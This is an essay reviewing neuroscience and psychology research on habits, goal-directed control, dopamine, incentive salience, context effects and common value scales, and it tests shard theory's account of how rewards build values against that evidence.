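Habits and goal-directed actions seem to depend on different parts of the striatum. Yin, Knowlton and Balleine (2004), in *Lesions of dorsolateral striatum preserve outcome expectancy but disrupt habit formation*, damaged the dorsolateral striatum, the upper outer part, in some rats and gave others a sham operation. All the rats then learned to press a lever for sugar on interval schedules. After an injection made them averse to the sugar, both groups drank less of it, by similar amounts. Rats with an intact striatum nevertheless kept pressing the lever, whereas rats with dorsolateral damage pressed less. In a second experiment, damage to the dorsomedial striatum, the upper inner part, did not have this effect.

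Testing whether goal-directed action needs the dorsomedial striatum requires training that would normally leave rats sensitive to devaluation. Yin, Balleine and others used such training in a 2005 experiment and found that damage to the rear of the dorsomedial striatum made the rats insensitive to both devaluation and contingency degradation.

Damage to each area impairs one kind of control and spares the other, a pattern neuroscientists call a double dissociation. *Integrating cortico-limbic-basal ganglia architectures for learning model-based and model-free navigation strategies* reports a strong consensus that habits need the dorsolateral striatum, but calls the double dissociation only "possible".

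Faure, Haberland and colleagues (2005), in *Lesion to the Nigrostriatal Dopamine System Disrupts Stimulus-Response Habit Formation*, found that rats form habits poorly after damage to the dopamine fibres that supply the dorsal striatum. Daw, Niv and Dayan note in *Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control* (2005) that animals with this kind of damage learn a task fairly normally but remain sensitive to devaluation even after long training.

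The lesion results are hard to reconcile with one reading of the juice story. If planned actions develop from reflexes, rats that can't form the reflex should have trouble forming the plan. Instead, they learn the action and still perform it for its outcome. Shard theorists could reply that the surgeons operated on adult rats, whose reflex stage was long over. That is possible, but the juice story would then apply only to infancy and wouldn't explain how an adult comes to value something new.

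The anatomical division is also less clear-cut than the lesion studies suggest. In *Distinct recruitment of dorsomedial and dorsolateral striatum erodes with extended training*, rats as a group ignored devaluation after both early and extended training, so the test detected no goal-directed phase. Some rats were more sensitive to devaluation than others, but their sensitivity did not correlate substantially with activity in either area. In a 2025 rat study, *Dorsomedial striatal neuroinflammation causes excessive goal-directed action control by disrupting astrocyte function*, inflammation in the dorsomedial striatum increased goal-directed control, whereas destroying tissue there reduces it.

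### How the brain might choose between them

If two systems can each control the same action, the brain needs a way to choose between them. Daw and colleagues treat this choice as a question of accuracy. In their account, the dorsolateral system is model-free, meaning that it stores a single number for each action, learned from TD errors, for how much reward usually follows. A system centred on the prefrontal cortex is model-based, meaning that it calculates this number when the animal needs it, by following the likely consequences of each action.

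In a simple example, a rat presses a lever to deliver food and then enters a tray to eat it, and eating is worth 1. After training, the model-free system has stored a value of 1 for pressing, with no record of what the food is. The model-based system calculates the same value by following the steps from the lever to the food. If the rat comes to dislike the food, the value of eating drops to 0, and so does the calculated value of pressing. The stored value stays at 1 until the rat presses again and the outcome is worse than that value predicted.

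Both methods can be inaccurate. A stored value improves slowly because information about the food affects the values of earlier actions only over many trials. Calculating a value uses every experience immediately, but each additional step adds some error. Daw and colleagues propose that the brain estimates how uncertain the two values are and acts on the more certain one.

In the simulations, calculated values were more certain than stored values early in training. With practice, the stored value of pressing the lever became more certain, and pressing turned into a habit. The value of entering the tray took one less step to calculate, so that action stayed under model-based control, as it seems to in rats. The simulations also fit the finding that rats trained with two actions and two foods stay goal-directed. These rats have less experience of each action, which harms the stored values more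 than the calculated ones.

Shard theorists could use this account to predict when a shard's reflexes will take over from its plans. But it doesn't fit easily with the idea of bidding, in which all the active influences contribute to a decision, because under Daw and colleagues' rule the less certain value has no effect. Perez and Dickinson's model is closer to bidding because its habitual and goal-directed systems add together to determine how fast the rat presses.

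### The two-step task

Experimenters can run a devaluation test well only once on each animal. In *Model-based influences on humans’ choices and striatal prediction errors*, Daw, Gershman and colleagues (2011) designed a task that can distinguish stored values from planning many times in the same person. Seventeen volunteers first chose between two symbols. Each symbol led to its own coloured screen 70% of the time and to the other symbol's screen 30% of the time. The volunteers then chose between two more symbols on that screen and sometimes won money. The chances of winning drifted over 201 trials, so the volunteers had to keep learning.

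Suppose symbol A usually leads to a pink screen and symbol B to a blue one. Every option starts with a value of 0.5, a win counts as 1, and the learner corrects half of each error. A volunteer chooses A, lands on the blue screen by chance, picks a symbol there and wins.

In the simplest model-free strategy, the win strengthens the choice of A, whose value rises to 0.75. A model-based learner instead raises the value of the winning blue symbol to 0.75, while the pink symbols stay at 0.5. The first two symbols are then worth

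A = 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.75 = 0.575

B = 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.75 = 0.675

| Strategy | Value of A | Value of B | Preferred next choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model-free | 0.75 | 0.5 | A |
| Model-based | 0.575 | 0.675 | B |

The planner switches to B because B is more likely to lead back to the blue screen.

The volunteers seemed to use both stored and calculated (model-based) values. Winning made them more likely to repeat their first choice, but the effect depended on whether that choice had led to the usual screen. In the model that fitted their choices best, stored values had a median weight of 61% and calculated values 39%. On brain scans, the prediction-error signal in the lower striatum reflected both kinds of value, although many researchers had expected it to reflect stored values alone. Calculated values contributed more to the signal in people who planned more. The scans measured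 blood oxygen, not dopamine, but the result is hard to reconcile with two entirely separate systems.

The behavioural evidence for a mixture has since weakened. In 2020 Carolina Feher da Silva and Todd Hare gave participants more detailed instructions and found that their choices were mostly model-based, with little or no simple model-free influence. They also showed that a purely model-based learner who misunderstands the task can appear to use a mixture, and that many participants do misunderstand it. Later versions of the task often explain more. Participants in the 2026 study *Dissecting the interplay of model-based control, impulsivity and compulsivity on self-control* knew how the screens were linked to their first choices and had 25 practice trials.

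Motivation could also matter. Simulations in *When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off?* show that planning does not improve performance on the original task, so participants who could plan had little reason to make the effort.

*Model-Free RL or Action Sequences?* examines whether people combine two choices into one routine. Someone who wins after choosing A and then the left-hand symbol may repeat the whole routine, and so go back to A, without having stored a value for A itself. The experiments produced evidence of such routines, but also of model-free learning that the routines couldn't explain.

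### Whether practice makes people habitual

Elizabeth Tricomi, Bernard Balleine and John O'Doherty reported the best-known evidence of habit formation in people in 2009. Participants pressed buttons to earn snacks, for either one day or three, and then ate one of the snacks until they no longer wanted it. Afterwards, those who had trained for one day pressed less for that snack, but those who had trained for three days did not. Over the longer training, activity also increased at the rear of the putamen, a part of the human striatum that roughly corresponds to the rat's dorsolateral area.

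Other researchers have had trouble reproducing this. In 2018 Sanne de Wit and colleagues described five failed attempts to make people habitual through extra training, including two attempts to repeat the 2009 experiment. Eva Pool and colleagues then organised a larger, preregistered test in four laboratories, and reported in 2022 that the amount of training had no overall effect. An exploratory analysis suggested that calmer participants became more habitual with training, while more stressed participants were habitual from the start. That would explain the mixed results, but it needs a separate test.

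Experiments with time pressure give clearer results. Robert Hardwick and colleagues (2019) had people practise for several days which key to press for each symbol, then changed the correct keys for some symbols. People usually pressed the new key when they had time to prepare, but often pressed the old one when they had to respond after roughly half a second. The practised response evidently persisted, and people could override it if they had time.

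This may be why devaluation experiments so often fail in humans. A volunteer who has just eaten too many crisps can work out what the experimenter is testing and can easily control a button press. But the experiment with swapped keys isn't a direct substitute for devaluation, because it changed the correct response rather than the value of an outcome. The evidence that practice makes an action independent of its outcome is still much stronger in rats than in people.

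### Habits without stored values

Kevin Miller, Amitai Shenhav and Elliot Ludvig argued in 2019 that habits do not store values at all. In their model, every action has a strength *H* in a given situation, and the strength changes according to what the animal does there:

*H* ← *H* + α(*c* − *H*)

Here *c* is 1 for the action the animal takes and 0 for the alternatives. If α is 0.1, an action that starts with a strength of 0 reaches about 0.65 after ten repetitions, whether or not any of them earned a reward. Reward matters only because a separate goal-directed system uses it to choose actions. The action prediction errors in the tail of the mouse striatum have the same form.

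The model reproduces the shift to habit with long training and explains why interval schedules favour habits. It also fits Daw and colleagues' finding that volunteers in the two-step experiment tended to repeat their first choice from the previous trial whether or not it had led to a reward.

In 2025 the psychologist Anne Collins proposed a similar account of how people learn by trial and error. Her evidence comes from tasks in which participants learn which key goes with each picture. With only a few pictures, people can hold the correct answers in working memory, the small amount of information a person can keep in mind at once. With more pictures they have to rely on a slower process, which researchers had generally taken to be reinforcement learning. Collins found that people's errors were more consistent with a habit process that strengthens whatever choice a person makes, even a wrong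 one. In her account, working memory and habit together produce what looks like value learning.

These accounts contradict shard theory's claim that reward directly strengthens the preceding behaviour. If they are right, reward affects what people choose to do, and doing it repeatedly builds the habit. A shard theorist could still say that the goal-directed system learns from reward which outcomes are worth pursuing, which would preserve the idea that people value juice itself. But the baby's first grabbing reflex would need another explanation, because the baby has no plan to start it. Accounts based purely on repetition also have to explain why artificial dopamine bursts make rodents repeat an action. Collins's tasks use arbitrary pictures and keys, so they are weak evidence about attachments that grow over years.

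### Reflexes first or plans first

In the standard account of the rat experiments, an action is goal-directed at first and becomes habitual with practice. Shard theory's juice story runs in the opposite direction, from reflex to planning. Some evidence from child development supports that order. *Goal-directed learning and obsessive–compulsive disorder* notes that goal-directed control appears later in childhood than habit learning. Ulrike Klossek and colleagues tested this in 2008 with children aged one to four, who touched pictures on a screen to watch cartoon clips. After the children had watched one clip until they were bored with it, those over two mostly avoided the picture that played it, while younger children touched both pictures about equally.

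Both sequences could be correct because they describe different periods. A baby has to build a world model before it can plan, whereas an adult rat already has one when it first sees a lever, so it can quickly learn what the lever does. Young children might also have failed the test for other reasons, such as difficulty remembering which picture played which clip.

Even so, the evidence fits two systems that learn side by side better than one gradual path from reflex to planning. Rats with dorsolateral damage can act on goals without forming the habit, and rats with dorsomedial damage can still form the habit after losing goal-directed control. A gradual path also doesn't obviously explain why practice should make an action less sensitive to its outcome, since more experience ought to improve the world model. The two systems probably share information, given the mixed signal in the human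 striatum, but neither seems to be an early version of the other.

Pope and Turner could respond that a shard contains both habits and goal-directed influences, since the same rewards can produce both. Devaluation would then affect the two differently. A child who has gone off juice would stop planning trips to the kitchen but might still grab a pouch from the table. The shared reward history doesn't help predict this difference. To predict it, the theory would need to specify which system controls each action, and the founding post doesn't.

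The juice story may also have the wrong starting point for many things adults come to value. Someone might take up running because a doctor has warned them about their heart, and a year later put on their running shoes without thinking about the warning. This runner planned to run before running had become a habit or brought any reward. *Shard Theory: Is It True for Humans?* makes a related criticism, that the theory does not address top-down influences on what people learn to value.

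## Values that change with bodily need before any new learning

*Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"* (Robinson and Berridge, 2013) describes rats that had learned to avoid a cue for extremely salty water. After injections gave them an appetite for salt, they went straight to the cue, before they had tasted the salt in their new state. This conflicts with the idea that past reward builds values, because the rats had only ever found the salty water disgusting.

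### The salt experiment

Robinson and Berridge fitted 12 rats with a tube that delivered liquid directly into the mouth, because rats usually won't drink very salty water. A metal lever slid out of the cage wall with a sound before the tube delivered a 9% salt solution, about three times as salty as seawater. A second lever, on the opposite wall and with a different sound, came before sugar water. A third lever predicted nothing. The liquid came whatever the rats did, so this was Pavlovian learning, in which an animal learns that a cue predicts an event. In instrumental learning, such as pressing a lever for food, an animal learns what its own action produces.

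After at least 50 pairings, the rats approached and nibbled the sugar lever but turned away from the salt lever, sometimes pressing themselves against the opposite wall. Robinson and Berridge then injected them with two drugs that imitate the body's response to a severe lack of sodium, a state that laboratory rats don't normally experience. The next day, the researchers presented the levers without any liquid. The first time the salt lever appeared, the rats approached it and were sniffing and nibbling it within a few seconds. They also pressed it more than ten times as much as on any earlier day.

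The rats approached the sugar lever about as much as before and still ignored the third lever, which predicted nothing, so the drugs had not simply made them more active or more interested in levers. Robinson and Berridge acknowledge that experience with the sugar lever may have helped the rats treat another lever as attractive, but this wouldn't explain why the rats chose the salt lever over the third.

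Later that day, salt again followed the salt lever. The rats now licked their paws and stuck out their tongues at the taste, as rats do for sugar, but tasting the salt didn't make the lever any more attractive. Five days later, when their sodium levels had recovered, the lever was much less attractive, although they hadn't tasted the strong solution again.

A temporal-difference learner would have kept avoiding the salt lever until it tasted the salt in its new state. Robinson and Berridge also cite earlier experiments that give the finding some support, in which rats that needed salt drank more of an almond or banana solution that had previously come with salt.

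In 21 other rats, Robinson and Berridge measured Fos, a protein that many neurons produce after strong activity. They compared rats in a normal state with rats that needed salt, some of which also saw the salt lever or tasted salt. Need and lever together raised Fos by 1,700% in one part of the nucleus accumbens and by more than 450% in the midbrain area that contains dopamine neurons. Need alone had smaller effects in fewer areas. The groups were small, and Fos builds up too slowly to show whether this activity caused the approach to the lever or resulted from it.

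### "Wanting" and "liking"

Berridge explains the result with incentive salience, the motivational pull of a cue or reward. He calls this pull "wanting" and distinguishes it from "liking", the pleasure of the reward. He puts both words in quotation marks because neither has to be conscious. Researchers usually judge a rat's "wanting" by how eagerly it approaches something and its "liking" by its facial reactions to a taste.

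Berridge and Robinson (1998), in *What is the role of dopamine in reward*, argued that dopamine makes rewards motivating but causes neither pleasure nor learning about reward. The claim about learning is hard to reconcile with the later laser experiments, in which dopamine bursts restored learning that an expected reward had blocked. Piquet, Tensaouti and Parkes (2025), in *Dopamine and learning*, discuss a newer study that likewise found that dopamine drives learning through prediction errors and doesn't simply make a reward seem more valuable.

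The salt experiment shows that an animal's present motivation can differ from the value it has learned. It doesn't separate "wanting" from "liking", because both changed. In more than 80% of the rats, the lever alone produced some of the facial reactions that normally accompany a pleasant taste.

Zhang, Berridge and colleagues (2009), in *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience*, express this difference as a formula. They begin with the usual estimate of a cue's value, *r* + γ*V*(next), and add a factor κ (kappa) for the animal's current state. κ is 1 if the state is the same as during learning, higher if the animal's need has grown and lower if it has shrunk. There are two versions:

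"wanting" = κ*r* + γ*V*(next)

"wanting" = *r* + log κ + γ*V*(next)

Suppose the salt lever has a learned value of −1.3, all of it from *r*, and salt need raises κ to 10. The first version multiplies the two to give −13, so the rat should avoid the lever even more. The second adds the natural logarithm of κ, giving −1.3 + 2.3 = 1, so the rat should approach. Zhang and colleagues use multiplication for most changes in the strength of a motivation and addition when the motivation can change from repulsion to attraction. This describes the behaviour well, but the formula can predict less because they choose the version to suit the situation.

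The formula also needs a way to apply κ only to the salt lever. A stored value of −1.3 doesn't record whether the lever came before salt or an electric shock. Robinson and Berridge accept that the rats must have remembered that this lever was followed by saltiness.

### Dopamine's effect on present behaviour

If incentive salience works as Berridge proposes, dopamine must affect what an animal does now as well as what it learns. Models of temporal-difference learning usually assume that dopamine affects an animal's response to a cue only by changing the cue's stored value. The preprint *Phasic dopamine drives conditioned responding beyond its role in learning* (Hennig, Burrell and colleagues, 2026) challenges that assumption with data analysis and computer models. The results suggest that bursts of dopamine also influence the response directly, and a single prediction-error signal that affects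 both learning and responding can explain this. The team includes Uchida and Gershman, who have both defended the prediction-error account, so this is a revision of that account by its supporters.

Bakhurin, Hughes and colleagues (2025) report a result that is harder to fit into it. They used force sensors to measure the small movements of mice whose heads were held still. Some dopamine neurons were active when a mouse pushed forwards and others when it pushed backwards, regardless of learning or how predictable the reward was.

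Neither study tested salt need, but a direct effect of dopamine might explain the rats' behaviour. If need made the lever trigger a larger dopamine burst, the burst could have drawn the rats towards the lever before any connection had time to strengthen. Shard theory mainly treats reward as shaping later decisions, so it would have to add this immediate effect to dopamine's role in learning.

### When animals have to taste the outcome first

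Experiments by Anthony Dickinson and Bernard Balleine seem to contradict the salt result. Byrnes compares the two in *Incentive Learning vs Dead Sea Salt Experiment* (2024). In one experiment, hungry rats learned to press a lever for sugar water and pull a chain for food pellets. The researchers then made the rats thirsty instead of hungry and disconnected the lever and chain. Although sugar water would have relieved their thirst, the rats pressed the lever no more often than they pulled the chain. Rats that had drunk the sugar water while thirsty before learning to use the lever pressed it much more.

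Dickinson and Balleine call this incentive learning. An animal has to experience an outcome in a particular bodily state to learn what the outcome is worth in that state. *Animal emotion* describes a 1992 study by Balleine in which rats that were not hungry learned to press a lever for an unfamiliar food. When they later became hungry, they pressed more only if they had already tasted the food while hungry. *The positive valence system, adaptive behaviour and the origins of reward* reports the same effect in reverse, where rats that learn to press a lever while hungry don't immediately press less when full.

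Thirsty rats immediately press the lever more if the sugar water is dilute enough. Dickinson and Balleine suggest that very weak sugar water tastes like plain water, which the rats have already learned to value by often drinking it when thirsty.

### Why cues and actions may differ

Salt could be a special case because a severe shortage can kill, but a 1983 experiment by Dickinson and Nicholas, described by Byrnes, makes this unlikely to be the whole explanation. Some rats pressed a lever for salt water and got plain water without pressing, while others had the opposite arrangement. When the researchers later induced a need for salt and gave no liquid, both groups pressed more, by the same amount. If the rats had been pressing to get salt, those whose lever had provided it should have increased their pressing more. Byrnes thinks that the cage itself reminded the rats of salt and excited them,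 and that the lever was an obvious thing to act on.

The delay before the outcome may matter more. In the Robinson and Berridge experiment, the salt lever stayed out for eight seconds, and salt arrived as soon as the lever withdrew. A rat that presses a lever for food has to walk to the food compartment and push open a flap. In his 1992 study, Balleine noticed that hunger affected lever pressing and flap opening differently. Rats trained hungry and tested full pressed often but did not go into the compartment, while rats trained full and tested hungry pressed slowly but went in often. The smell of food near the flap might have caused this difference, but a more careful experiment in 1995 also found that actions closer to the food depended less on incentive learning.

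Opening a flap is an action too, so the difference between Pavlovian and instrumental learning can't fully explain these results. Byrnes suggests that the brain makes two kinds of prediction. The first is a general estimate of how good a plan is, which the brain learns from experience and can apply to distant outcomes. The second is more specific, such as a prediction that salt is about to arrive. These specific predictions go to the hypothalamus and brainstem, where inborn circuits respond according to the body's needs. The predictions fade if the outcome is more than a few seconds or steps away.

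Dickinson has described a similar experience of his own. On holiday in Sicily he ate watermelon one afternoon, drank too much wine and was sick that evening. The next morning he was thirsty and set off to buy more watermelon. He began to feel nauseous only when he got close enough to see it, and he gagged when he put some in his mouth. In Byrnes's terms, the general estimate still favoured watermelon, while the prediction of nausea became strong only when the fruit was near. In January 2026 Byrnes added that he had probably oversimplified, because Dickinson might have felt sick just thinking about watermelon after gagging on it. People may therefore make specific predictions further ahead than this story suggests.

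Robinson and Berridge emphasize the cue more. They argue that a lever that signals salt can itself become attractive, whereas an animal deciding whether to act relies on its memory of how good the outcome was. Both explanations could be right, since a cue that comes immediately before an outcome may be the easiest way to activate a specific prediction of it.

### How a shard theorist might reply

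A shard theorist could treat bodily need as part of the context that activates a shard. Pope already allows for internal triggers, such as noticing a rude thought. On this view, a rat that drinks sugar water when thirsty forms a shard that activates the next time it is thirsty, and a rat without that experience has no such shard. This explains incentive learning very well.

It doesn't explain why the rats approached the salt lever, because no reward had ever strengthened that behaviour in any bodily state. The unfamiliar state might have weakened their learned avoidance, but that alone should have led them to ignore the salt lever, as they ignored the third one. *Reward Bases* (Millidge, Song and colleagues, 2024) makes a similar point about temporal-difference learning. Even a learner that includes hunger or salt need in its description of a situation has to experience an outcome in that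 state to learn the outcome's value there.

Byrnes raises a possible defense of this reply, though he doesn't think it is the most likely explanation. The rats may occasionally have been slightly short of salt while growing up, and their food probably tasted a little salty. They could have learned then that salt is good when they need it, much as thirsty rats seem to apply what they know about water to weak sugar water. But these mild experiences would have had to outweigh at least 50 recent occasions when the lever came before a disgusting taste.

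Another reply is that the reward circuit itself takes account of bodily state, so salt produces reward when the animal needs it. Good evidence supports this. *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium* reports that dopamine neurons in rats fire less than usual when the animals taste salt in a normal state. When the rats are short of sodium, the same taste makes these neurons fire even more than sugar does. *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding* models this by making reward depend on how far the body is from its healthy balance.

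But a reward can't strengthen anything until it arrives, and the rats approached the lever before they tasted the salt again. Millidge and colleagues point out that such models usually store a single overall value, so the animal's behaviour would change only after it tasted the salt. Planning with a world model doesn't solve the problem by itself either, because a rat that imagines the salt still has to judge whether it would be good, and its only memories of the solution are unpleasant.

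The reply works if the inborn circuit also responds to a prediction of salt, as Byrnes proposes. Genes could plausibly build such a circuit because salt has its own taste receptors, so this is consistent with Turner's argument about what genes can access. However, the attraction would come from an inborn response to a learned prediction, not from a tendency that reward had strengthened. Shard theorists would have to accept that some influences on decisions don't get their direction from past reward.

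### Separate predictions for each kind of reward

Millidge and colleagues show how a small change to temporal-difference learning could produce the same behaviour. In their reward bases model, the brain keeps a separate prediction for each kind of reward, such as salt or sugar. Each prediction *V*ᵢ has its own error:

δᵢ = *r*ᵢ + γ*V*ᵢ(next) − *V*ᵢ(now)

Here *r*ᵢ is the amount of that reward, not how pleasant it is. When the animal encounters a cue, its brain multiplies each prediction by the current need for that reward, *m*ᵢ, and adds the results:

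*V* = *m*₁*V*₁ + *m*₂*V*₂ + …

Millidge and colleagues suggest that *m*ᵢ could depend on the difference between the body's ideal level of a substance and its present level. For salt, *m*ᵢ would be negative when the body has too much and positive when it has too little, even if the animal has never been short of salt before.

Suppose the weight for sugar is always 1, and the weight for salt is −1 in a normal state and 2 when the rat needs salt. If each lever fully predicts its liquid, the values are:

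| Lever | Salt prediction | Sugar prediction | Value in normal state | Value when salt is low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salt | 1 | 0 | −1 | 2 |
| Sugar | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Only the salt lever's value changes, as in the experiment. The model reproduces this result because it applies the weights after learning. If the brain had weighted the salt before storing its value, it would have stored only −1 and would have to taste salt again to correct that value.

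There is some evidence that dopamine neurons distinguish between rewards as the model requires. Millidge and colleagues reanalysed recordings of 19 dopamine neurons from one monkey that received juice or banana. Seven of the neurons responded differently to a reward's value depending on whether it was juice or banana. Most of the neurons seemed to respond to a mixture of the two, and the model can still learn from such signals. But this is very little data, and Millidge and colleagues call the test preliminary.

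They also fitted the model to an experiment in which rats ate one of two rewards until they were full. On the first trial afterwards, the lever for that reward produced less dopamine than the lever for the other. This is a weaker test than the salt experiment, because the rats could have learned that the reward was worth less while they were filling up on it.

The model explains incentive learning less well. If all actions depended on these reweighted predictions, a rat that had learned to press a lever for food while hungry should press less as soon as it was full. But it presses less only after it has eaten the food while full. Millidge and colleagues don't claim that the brain makes every decision this way. Their model fits responses to cues for immediate rewards, but actions further from the reward seem to need another process.

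The reward bases model preserves part of shard theory, because the rat still learns its predictions from experience and several of them combine to affect a decision, much as shards bid on a plan. But the rat learns only that the lever means salt. Whether that prediction attracts or repels it depends on an inborn measure of its current need. The model therefore replaces shard theory's claim that reward strengthens a tendency to seek or avoid something, at least for rewards of this kind.

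An animal's history can still affect how strongly it wants something. Millidge and colleagues cite a study in which fish that first encountered a stimulus when hungry later chose it more often than fish that first encountered it when full. To account for such findings, they add a rule that makes learning faster when the need is greater.

The salt experiment also covers only a need that the body can measure directly. The brain may have similar measures for water, several nutrients and perhaps social contact. If it has one for social contact, loneliness could strengthen a person's desire to see a friend without the person learning anything new about that friend. Millidge and colleagues suggest that the brain might also learn new categories of reward, but they don't specify how. Past reinforcement could still determine whether a person seeks or avoids a value such as honesty, which no known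 bodily need supports.

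## Context, competition and a common scale of value

A need for salt changed rats' attraction to a lever without any new learning. According to shard theory, surroundings also matter, because a learned influence is strongest in situations like those in which it formed. In this theory, "context" means whatever triggers the influence, such as a familiar kitchen. Many psychologists instead use the word for the other options available while a person learns what one of them is worth. A child at a party may want cake because the room looks like earlier parties, or because the only other food is celery. Both kinds of context affect choice, but Pope and Turner's account is almost entirely about triggers.

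### Responses that return in another place

Good evidence for triggers comes from research on extinction, the fading of a learned response when its usual outcome stops. In a 1979 experiment by Mark Bouton and Robert Bolles, rats learned to fear a tone that came before a shock in one chamber. They then heard the tone without shocks in a different chamber until they stopped reacting to it. When they heard the tone in the first chamber again, their fear returned.

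Psychologists call this renewal, and it also happens with actions that earn food. In 2011 Bouton and colleagues taught rats to press a lever for food in one chamber, then withheld the food in a second chamber until the rats stopped pressing. They reported that the rats started pressing again when returned to the first chamber, although the lever still produced nothing.

A TD learner that stores one value for the tone can't show renewal. If extinction brings that value from −1 back to 0, no trace of the original learning remains to bring back the fear. Bouton proposes that extinction leaves the original learning in place and adds a second lesson, that the tone is safe in the chamber where extinction took place. That fits shard theory's juice story, in which early rules can survive as new ones accumulate.

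Another of Bouton's results is harder to predict from shard theory. Rats also start pressing again, though less, in a third chamber where they have learned neither to press nor to stop. The lesson to press carried over better than the lesson to stop, whereas both should have weakened together if unfamiliar surroundings weakened every influence equally. Bouton suggests that animals start to take account of where they are once a cue has had more than one meaning, so whatever they learn second depends more on context. Pope and Turner's rule about similarity doesn't include this effect of order.

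Habits may also depend on context more than goal-directed actions do. Eric Thrailkill and Bouton found in 2015 that rats pressed a lever less when moved to a new chamber. The results suggested that the move weakened only the habitual part of their pressing, while the part that depended on wanting the food transferred. If people are similar, an unfamiliar kitchen should interfere with a child's automatic reach for a juice pouch more than with the child's plan to find juice.

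### Values learned by comparison

The other kind of context affects how much people learn from a reward. Stefano Palminteri and colleagues (2015) had people learn which symbol in each pair was better. With some pairs, participants could win half a euro or nothing, and with others they could lose half a euro or nothing. The worse symbol in a winning pair paid out a quarter of the time, so it earned 12.5 cents on average. The better symbol in a losing pair lost 12.5 cents on average. When participants later chose between these two symbols, they tended to prefer the one that lost money, but only if they had seen the results of both the chosen and unchosen symbols during training.

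In 2018 Sophie Bavard, Palminteri and colleagues found similar errors with rewards of different sizes. They explain them by range adaptation, in which the brain judges each reward against the best and worst outcomes available in that setting:

relative reward = (*R* − *R*min) / (*R*max − *R*min)

Their 2021 study tested this in 800 people, using one pair of symbols that could give 10 points and another that could give 1. All the symbols could also give nothing, so any win counts as 1 on the relative scale.

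| Symbol | Average points | Average relative reward |
|---|---|---|
| 75% chance of 10 points | 7.5 | 0.75 |
| 25% chance of 10 points | 2.5 | 0.25 |
| 75% chance of 1 point | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 25% chance of 1 point | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The relative scale leads to the right choice within each pair but fails when options from different pairs are compared. A 25% chance of 10 points is worth more than three times as much as a 75% chance of 1 point, yet participants chose it less than half the time. Easier training increased these errors, as Bavard and colleagues expected if people learn relative values more thoroughly when the comparison is clear.

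Similarity to past situations doesn't explain this, because both symbols were in an unfamiliar pairing. Both should have become less attractive, which gives no reason to prefer the less rewarding one. The participants had apparently learned a value that depended on an alternative no longer in front of them. By the same logic, a child who always gets juice instead of water may come to value juice more than a child who gets it instead of lemonade does, even if both drink the same amount.

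Shard theorists could accept this by saying that the brain adjusts reward for the alternatives before strengthening anything. But Gaia Molinaro and Anne Collins proposed in 2023 that people find it rewarding to pick the better of two options, and that this internal reward adds to the points. Points in a computer game may encourage this feeling more than food would. On either explanation, the size of the reward alone doesn't predict how strong a value it builds.

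### How the brain releases an action

Pope and Turner's metaphor of bidding has a possible counterpart in the basal ganglia, a group of structures beneath the cortex that includes the striatum. Their output neurons fire almost constantly and inhibit the brain's movement centres. When D1 neurons in the striatum fire, they inhibit some of these output neurons, which allows a movement to go ahead, a process called disinhibition. D2 neurons, the striatum's other main output cells, act through a longer route that strengthens the inhibition of movement. In 2010, Alexxai Kravitz and colleagues showed that activating D1 neurons with light made mice move more, while activating D2 neurons made them freeze or slow down.

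A reader of the founding post pointed out that bidding closely resembles Stephan Guyenet's description of how the lamprey selects behaviours. The lamprey is a jawless fish whose basal ganglia have much the same layout as ours. In Guyenet's account, different regions of its pallium, which corresponds to our cortex, handle behaviours such as tracking prey, attaching to a rock and fleeing. Each region sends the striatum a bid whose strength depends on the fish's surroundings and internal state. The striatum selects the strongest bid and lifts the restraint on only that behaviour. The reader took the resemblance as independent support for shard theory.

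The comparison supports competition, but not shard theory's version of it. A lamprey could flee or attach to rocks without having values built by reward. Its bids are also for movements it could make now, and the strongest wins outright, whereas Pope and Turner's account requires several influences to act together on an imagined plan. Suppose three influences favour staying at home, each with a strength of 2, and one favours going to a party, with a strength of 5. The person goes to the party if the strongest influence wins, but stays at home, by 6 to 5, if the strengths add up.

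Research in mammals has also complicated the idea that the basal ganglia choose between actions. Guohong Cui and colleagues reported in 2013 that D1 and D2 neurons both become active as a mouse starts to move, so it isn't simply that D1 neurons promote movement and D2 neurons prevent it. D2 neurons may be suppressing rival movements. David Thura and Paul Cisek (2017) recorded from the basal ganglia of monkeys deciding which of two targets to reach for as evidence accumulated. While the monkeys were deciding, activity there reflected a growing urgency to decide, not which target the evidence favored. It then reflected the commitment to one target. If this is typical, most of the weighing happens in the cortex, and the basal ganglia help determine when it ends.

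### One scale for different goods

Many neuroeconomists, who study the brain's role in economic decisions, think that weighing options depends on a common scale of value. On this hypothesis, the brain converts different goods, such as juice and company, into one quantity so that it can compare them.

Camillo Padoa-Schioppa and John Assad reported the best-known evidence in 2006. They let monkeys choose between different amounts of two juices. If a monkey was equally likely to take one drop of grape juice or three of apple, the researchers could infer that a drop of grape was worth three drops of apple to that monkey. They then recorded neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex. Some neurons' firing rates varied with the value of one of the juices on offer, and others responded only to which juice the monkey chose. A third group's firing rates varied with the value of the chosen juice whatever its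 flavour, so these neurons would fire at about the same rate for one drop of grape as for three of apple. The location of the juice on the screen and the eye movement needed to choose it made little difference to the neurons' firing.

In people, brain scans most often show such signals in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, the lower middle part of the frontal lobe. Vikram Chib and colleagues (2009) found that activity in one part of it rose with the value of money, snacks and small consumer goods. This doesn't prove that the same neurons respond to all three, because each point in a scan combines the activity of very many neurons. Daniel McNamee and colleagues (2013) examined finer patterns of activity and found a value signal in one part of this region that was similar across categories of goods, as well as other signals that were specific to a category.

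Benjamin Hayden and Yael Niv rejected the common-scale hypothesis in a 2021 paper. They argue that a neuron whose firing rises with value may be responding to something that usually changes along with value, such as attention, arousal or preparation for an action. An experimenter may also be able to calculate a value from a monkey's choices even if the monkey's brain never made that calculation. People can often choose between two options without giving either an overall value, for example by taking the cheaper of two similar products. Hayden and Niv suggest that animals may mostly learn directly what to do in each situation, and that reward changes what they tend to do without the brain storing how much anything is worth.

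Padoa-Schioppa's group has since provided evidence that the signals affect choice. In 2020 Sébastien Ballesta and colleagues passed weak electric currents through the orbitofrontal cortex while monkeys considered two juices, and the monkeys' choices shifted as the value account predicted. This result makes it hard to treat the signals as a by-product in this task. However, a monkey that chooses between juices thousands of times may learn to use a scale it wouldn't otherwise need.

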